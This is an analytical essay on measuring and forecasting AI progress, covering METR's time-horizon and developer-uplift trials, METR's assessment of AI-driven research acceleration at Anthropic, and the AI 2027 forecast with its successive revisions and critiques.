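Many uses need more than an even chance of success, so the 80% horizon is often more relevant than the 50% horizon. On METR's own tasks, its published 80% horizons are more likely too low than too high, although critics say the opposite. In METR's March 2026 note, alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent AI models by up to 100%, and correcting for errors in human times might add another 20%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, every AI model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

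METR's trend may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with data that OpenAI and Google had released about how their own staff use AI. The 80% horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while figures extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam had to infer the METR figures from an index of other test scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But OpenAI also reported in the same week that its AI models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

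A gap of that size is consistent with what METR had been saying. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, and it compares a time horizon with what a new employee or freelancer could do, not someone who already knows the project. When it applied its method to visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. On this view, METR's measurements are accurate for its tasks, and the error is made by readers who apply them to other work. The same kind of distribution shift made AI models look better at medical diagnosis than the people using them turned out to be.

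If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work at OpenAI would trail METR's tasks by a year and a half, at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence, and staff may have handed over harder tasks as the AI models improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if the slower growth persists, the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time, and METR's 3.6 months can't be used to predict when AI will complete real work of a given length.

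## Estimates of how much AI speeds up software work and AI research

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do alone. It doesn't measure how much faster people work with the model's help, which researchers call uplift. Many published uplift figures come from asking users, and in 2025 METR found that users can think AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and their maintainers were strict about which changes they accepted. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer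 could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each.

It was important to list the tasks before the coin flip. Earlier field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or by leading people to split one change into several. Laboratory studies timed people on artificial exercises. One found a 56% speed-up in writing a very basic web server, but AI models had probably seen many of those in training.

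Becker and colleagues measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. The researchers also gave experts in economics and machine learning a detailed description of the study and asked them to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
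| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% longer. The interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is fairly weak evidence that AI slowed these developers down rather than making no difference. It is much stronger evidence against the forecasts, because a 24% saving lies far outside the interval.

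The developers recorded their own times, which would bias the result only if their errors differed with and without AI. Judging AI's overall effect was harder because nobody did the same task both ways, so each developer had to imagine how long a task would have taken the other way.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. METR (2025) also had an AI agent attempt a small set of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review, so on projects like these, developers often had more work to do after accepting an AI model's code.

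### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. The estimated time saving from AI was 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. But if AI's effect had stayed the same, a change as large as the one from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second would occur by chance only about one time in 40, taking the intervals at face value.

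People have both overstated and understated this result. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) responds to posts announcing that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, apparently because 19% and 18% look similar when their opposite signs are dropped.

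METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he or she had avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. With AI, all ten would take 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%. But the developer is unwilling to do the last three by hand and leaves them out of the trial, so the trial finds a saving of 10%. Now suppose that a quarter of developers refuse to take part, that AI would halve their working time, and that the rest are like the first developer. The average saving across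 all developers is then 31%, but the trial still finds 10%. Randomly choosing which tasks are done with AI doesn't correct this, because the choice only covers tasks that developers submit.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they tended to abandon the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI was too short. Other problems could make AI look better than it is. Some developers chose different kinds of work because AI was good at them, so the time they saved may exaggerate the value they gained.

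*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, gives some idea of the size of the bias. Overall, AI saved about 6% of the time spent on tasks. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, which is a premise of the selection argument. Even under assumptions chosen to favour a large speed-up, the estimate rose to only about 20%, although no re-analysis can recover the results of people who never joined the experiment.

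According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent AI models speed developers up materially. The evidence for a speedup is reasonable, since the known selection effects mostly hide gains, but the trial can't show how large it is. METR is considering shorter trials at higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop developers from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

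### Where the 2025 result applies

The 2025 result was probably right for the AI models, developers and tasks studied. It held up when Becker and colleagues varied the analysis, and the second trial can't refute it because its developers had newer tools. Becker and colleagues had warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later AI models. Anyone who still cited the result in 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down was ignoring how conditions had changed since the study.

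It's also risky to generalise from the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers, who, as O'Reilly reports, put their productivity gain at 50%. Dividing their estimated productivity of 1.5 times normal by the same factor would leave no gain. But the error could easily be smaller among people with more practice, or larger among people whose employer sells the tool. The trial shows that a self-reported gain of 50% might be no gain at all, but its results can't be used to correct everyone's estimates by the same factor.

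### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Uplift matters most inside AI companies, because AI that speeds up AI research could speed up its own improvement. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased AI models.

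METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure is a judgement that draws on non-public evidence, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The measurement behind it comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score so that it can still track progress after AI models max out any single test. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 points a year before that. The ratio would also be higher if progress in the earlier period was unusually slow.

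METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analysis choices. That range is wider than the interval around 1.9, so the choice of analysis matters at least as much as noise in the scores. The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' AI models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic tunes its AI models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

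A single jump could also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public AI models alone could fit one jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but he thinks adding the unreleased models rules that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same systems, so they add less information than two separate systems would.

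None of this shows why progress sped up. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI found were improving two to three times as fast as other AI models, had sped up progress earlier without AI doing the research. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train AI models didn't cause the latest acceleration, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain.

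If progress is R times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1 + s(R − 1) times as fast as before.

| Overall pace | AI's share is 50% | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The middle of the table matches the 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive from METR's figures. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive forecasting model, that pace had less than a 4% chance for November 2026, and they have since moved their forecasts earlier. But the calculation mixes two periods, because the 1.9 is an average since October 2025 and the 80% applies only to the acceleration at the end.

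### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence contained confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

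Suppose the hidden evidence is 50 times as likely if AI has greatly sped up progress than if it hasn't. A METR researcher who started at even odds would end at 98%. Now suppose an outside reader, who also starts at even odds, sees only METR's conclusion. If the reader thinks METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is four, and the reader should end at 80%. Stronger hidden evidence should raise the reader's confidence only if it makes METR less likely to be wrong, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

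METR's ties to Anthropic and its prior expectations both bear on its reliability. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's AI models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its finding.

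Redaction had already left the public with a less precise estimate than Anthropic's own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording was as consistent with 1.3 as with 1.97.

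### From faster coding to faster research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and growth in compute hasn't accelerated. If both used to contribute equally, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula that gives them equal weight:

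algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the left side takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. It rises to perhaps ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and need more labour to keep up the pace.

Cotra notes that this ninefold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure depends on labour's exponent. It would be about 16 if the exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and about six if it were 0.6. METR also reviewed staff surveys, so its estimate may not be independent of what staff believe. Still, if staff overestimate their speed-up by the factor of 1.5 from the 2025 trial, the actual speed-up would be eight-fold.

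An estimate based on the amount of code is lower. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to be half of a researcher's work, the same kind of formula implies that each researcher is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Applied in reverse, Cotra's steps convert that into a speedup of about 1.7 times for algorithmic progress and only about 1.3 times for overall progress. METR's figures are too high unless AI helps with much more than writing code or code output has grown a lot since June.

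The eightfold figure probably overstates useful output, too. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code on tasks where they could use AI. Easy code generation also encourages people to build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. *Vibe Coding* cites data from 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted into May 2026, while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the gains. If half of Anthropic's code were padding, the effect on overall progress would fall to a factor of about 1.2.

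People often disagree about the effect of faster coding because they disagree about whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments. The formula assumes that it partly can. If research instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double a researcher's output, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. Most of an eightfold increase in code would then be of little use. Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help settle this, since they would now spend very little of it coding if the proportions were fixed.

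### Earlier automation or a stronger feedback loop

Even if METR's figures are right, they don't equally support the two claims that Davidson (2026) separates in *Updates from METR report*: that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Suppose an advance that used to take a year now takes six months. If every later advance of that size also takes six months, full automation arrives sooner but the pace is steady. If the next takes five months and the one after that four, each advance is speeding up the next.

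Davidson sees strong evidence that automation will come earlier, because AI is better at research than he had thought and is improving faster. To assess the feedback loop, he asks how much research labour better AI supplies, how much that labour increases total research effort when compute is limited, and how much new capability that effort produces. He raised his estimate of the labour supplied a lot and his estimate of the capability produced a little. He thinks a near-doubling of progress without faster growth in computing power rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but a compute shortage could still slow research later.

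That inference about compute depends on METR's 80% guess. If AI supplied little of the extra labour, the past year shows little about what happens when labour grows and compute growth doesn't speed up. Davidson replies that people who doubt AI's role should conclude instead that research effort now yields more capability than they had thought, which also strengthens the loop. His reply holds if the higher yield lasts, but a one-off improvement in training methods would produce the same burst of progress without making later improvements easier.

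Davidson considers it an open question whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

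## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The feedback loop that Davidson studies is also the plot of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company automates its coding early in 2027, AI then takes over the research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median date of 2028 for AGI when the scenario was published, and co-author Eli Lifland had 2031. They considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but a forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. Much of the press coverage confused the two, and some newspapers later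 reported that the authors had been confident about 2027, although they had said otherwise.

### From a trend to a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer using 5% of its computing power.

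Their simpler method extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons until it reaches the task length they think a superhuman coder must handle. Brackets in the table show 80% ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
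| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal AI models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The forecast is the spread of dates a computer program produces by drawing a random value for each input, calculating a date from those values, and repeating this many times.

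METR's data support the first row fairly directly and the third only partly. METR had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and the 4.5-month figure is a compromise between them. The horizon a superhuman coder needs is almost entirely a judgement. Lifland first thought real coding work would require a horizon of about six months, then raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work. His range for this input covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at 4.5 months each.

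The second method, which the authors preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. It estimates when AI models will match about the best human score, then adds time for seven gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. The median gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic, at the 2024 pace of progress. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave gaps that add up to 75 months. They expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, so their higher total comes entirely from the other six gaps, most of which rest on very little data. FutureSearch's median from this method was 2032. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that the FutureSearch forecasters added about another year because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or not give superhuman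 coders full priority.

### A horizon that becomes infinite

In the runs where doublings get faster, each takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one, then n doublings take

T(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With T at 4.5 months and r at 0.9, this is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Starting from a horizon of H₀ in March 2025, the horizon after t months is

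H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.58,

which becomes infinite in December 2028. The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Months after March 2025 | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million years |

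After a year, the two curves are about 20 minutes apart, less than METR's uncertainty about a single AI model. Two years later, one has reached a week and a half of work and the other has reached five years of work.

The starting horizon H₀ doesn't affect the date at which the curve becomes infinite. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in a critique in mid-2025. If AI models had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, they would have started 36 doublings lower. With a constant doubling time, that would delay any given horizon by more than 13 years. On the accelerating curve, it delays Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months, from month 37 to month 45. A Reddit user made this change in the program, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because doublings don't accelerate in more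 than half of the runs.

Defenders of the forecast answered that nobody proposed to use the curve at 15 nanoseconds, and that acceleration should only begin once AI models can do tasks of reasonable length. That's fair, but the experiment still shows which inputs matter. The curve reaches infinity after T/(1 − r), where T is the first doubling time and r is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the range of 2.5 to 9 months for T puts infinity 25 to 90 months away. With T at 4.5 months, shortening each doubling by 5% also gives 90 months, and 15% gives 30. Yet the April forecast fixed this percentage at 10%, and Lifland only later added a range.

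One reason to expect some acceleration is that people who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may require new skills. Titotal doubted that this carries over to AI models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects. Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

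### The research speed-up and other criticisms

The time-horizon curve doesn't give the final date, because the program also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. In the authors' own example, AI makes algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. If u is the share of the distance covered so far, the speed-up was supposed to be

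1 + 0.1 × 75ᵘ,

but the code calculated 1.1 × 7.7ᵘ. Both give 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway, the intended speed-up is 1.87 and the coded one is 3.06. The program treats half of all progress as coming from computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so the overall pace lies midway between these figures and 1. With these values, a distance of 40 months at the 2024 pace takes 26 months under the intended formula and 21 under the coded one. Lifland and Jurkovic, in a note added in December 2025, put the effect on the median date at about nine months.

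Titotal had found another sign of a problem with the same formula. Applied to past years, it implied that research in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.

Other criticisms were that the program didn't match the written explanation. The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI models would reach the top human level in 2026, but the program used ranges that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. The authors also widely shared a graph as their prediction, but the program hadn't produced it. After comparing the graph with real runs, Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

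Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, withdrew one of the arguments for acceleration and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended using judgement on the RE-Bench curve, and he had a point, since titotal's unconstrained fit levelled off at 0.5 even though existing solutions already scored 1.0. He also argued that leaving out a factor for lack of data is itself an assumption, and usually a worse one. His updated forecasting models still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't change his overall median much, then added that it plausibly would. By July his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

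Some readers who accepted most of the critique still thought the forecast was useful, because people have to choose careers and governments have to write policy with or without a good forecasting model, and carrying on as before assumes a different, unstated forecast. They also thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, which the subject can't meet. This is a good defence for decisions that only require 2027 to be a serious possibility. It doesn't help someone whose plans depend on whether the median is 2027 or 2032, because that difference comes from the inputs with the least evidence. For that purpose, the model is mainly a check that its authors' beliefs are consistent with each other.

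### Six revisions

The group has changed both its dates and the milestones it forecasts, so its headline years aren't directly comparable.

| Date of revision | Milestone | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder, as defined above | Lifland's two forecasting models: 2027 to 2029, and 2028 to 2030 | New modelling after feedback |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Forecasting model with Lifland's median inputs: January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the curve, to December 2031 | New modelling |
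| February 2026 | None; a grading of the scenario's predictions | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later put at 75% | New evidence |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | New evidence and some changed judgement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 to November 2027. Lifland: mid-2030 to January 2030 | New modelling |
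| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo: around the end of 2028 to 2027. All the other authors: also 2027 | One new piece of evidence, and judgement about it |

The December revision came with a new forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still extends METR's trend, but ties it to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The authors broke down the five-year version of the delay:

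- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation. The old version had ignored diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed would double the pace of progress forever, and it contained the formula mistake as well.
- Lower projections of computing power and staff at the leading company added about one year.
- Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
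- Changes to other inputs added the last year, of which 0.6 years reflected slower growth in 80% time horizons than expected.

Only that 0.6 years clearly reflects new evidence about AI progress, although the lower projections may also reflect some. Most of the shift came from correcting errors and omissions that the authors could have found in April.

Lifland had allowed for such errors. In April 2025 his forecasting model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he put his own median at 2030 because he suspected unknown mistakes. In December he made the same kind of adjustment, moving the new forecasting model's date for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of allowance, but Lifland was guessing when he moved the dates later rather than earlier.

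The new version is still sensitive to acceleration, as the old one was. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model and notes that changing the one that governs acceleration could move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model has eight inputs.

### Progress against the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It expressed progress on each numerical prediction as a percentage of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Progress averaged 58% to 66% of the predicted pace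 across categories of prediction and 75% to 84% across individual predictions, so much of the apparent delay depended on how the graders averaged the results.

The misleading graph also made the forecast look much less accurate than it was. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph.

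The authors converted the pace into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar. The scenario's final phase, from automated coding to superintelligence, begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it begins after 32 months, in late 2027, and ends in mid-2029. At 75%, it begins around August 2027. The calculation assumes a constant pace, although the scenario is about progress speeding up. When the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the 65% figure gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

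Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI's effect on research speed was well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting effect. No one had measured the effect directly in either year, so this grade compares two of their own judgements.

### The move back towards 2027

Two months later the medians moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this to METR's revised tasks, results for three new AI models and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to four and Lifland to 4.5. All of these involve new data, though the doubling times also reflect further analysis of old data. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, which would take six to nine months at a constant doubling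 time and less if doublings accelerate. His median moved about 18 months earlier, so new data probably account for more than half of the change.

In August the group added two other ways of predicting Automated Coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave uplift the most weight. They define it as the factor U by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that U − 1 doubles every D months. The wait until uplift reaches the level U* that Automated Coder requires is then

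D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift required | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

This curve never becomes infinite, and the required uplift affects the forecast much less than the required horizon did. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the forecast depends heavily on current uplift, which METR's trials had shown to be very hard to measure.

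The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift (U) rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The authors argue that staff may exaggerate, but that the growth is real unless the exaggeration has grown too. That holds if staff overstate U − 1 by a constant factor. But if they overstate U itself by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the first figure becomes 0.83, which means that AI was slowing staff down. U − 1 is then negative at the start, so it has no doubling time.

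Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates, even though he had chosen the inputs without calculating the dates they would produce. This agreement is modest evidence, because one person chose all the inputs and one forecasting model processed them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift calculation before setting his own inputs. The update also makes clear that its dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were ambiguous about this, so part of the difference between older and newer dates may come from this assumption.

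The November revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from that assessment, which was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, they had put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with AI's effect on research well behind most other measures. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

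| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

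The first method is the weakest. It keeps fewer than 4% of the runs even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which are the most aggressive. Discarding the rest is correct if the model's equations are right, but a result this unlikely is also evidence that they are wrong. If a rival forecasting model had given the same result a 40% chance, someone who was 95% confident in the AI Futures Model should now be only about 66% confident. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

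The straight-line trend in research taste is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on automation speeding up progress further. It still requires the recent burst of progress to continue for most of a year.

### Responsiveness or instability

These revisions can be read as what good forecasters should do. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would move his dates earlier if trends in test scores continued at their current pace, but that he thought a slowdown was more likely. The pace continued, and in April he moved his dates earlier. He had also asked for data on uplift, and the group incorporated some when it became available.

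A forecaster whose median date moves three years later and then three years earlier was not necessarily overconfident, because a median can be a misleading guide to how much someone's beliefs have changed. Lifland's chance of automated coding by the end of 2027 was very roughly 30% in mid-2025, 12% that December, 17% in August 2026 and 60% in November. These figures involve some interpolation and treat slightly different milestones as one. The squared changes add up to about 0.22. A forecaster who starts at 30% and follows Bayes' rule should expect a total of 0.21 by the time the answer is known, and at 60% much of the uncertainty remains. Lifland's forecast therefore moved more than it should have, though most of the movement came from the November revision.

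Whether that revision was too large depends on how unlikely Lifland had previously thought the result. In August he gave Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027, so he probably gave the more advanced AI researcher no more than about 15% by the end of that year. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. A forecaster at 15% therefore has at most a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, because 30% of 50% is already 15%. By this test, Lifland's revision was surprising but not damning. The AI Futures Model did worse, because if a pace of 1.7 is now more likely than not, the chance of such a reversal was below 8% even with the most aggressive inputs.

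The ranges the forecasters set by judgement have therefore held up better than the ones they calculated with equations, though partly because they were so wide. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, and every later median falls inside it. Kokotajlo's August range for Automated Coder, January 2027 to April 2030, is much narrower, so events could more easily prove it wrong.

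There are also signs that the forecasters reacted slowly to new evidence. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to revise his forecast in that direction. In principle, a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision, so he should have already moved his forecast earlier.

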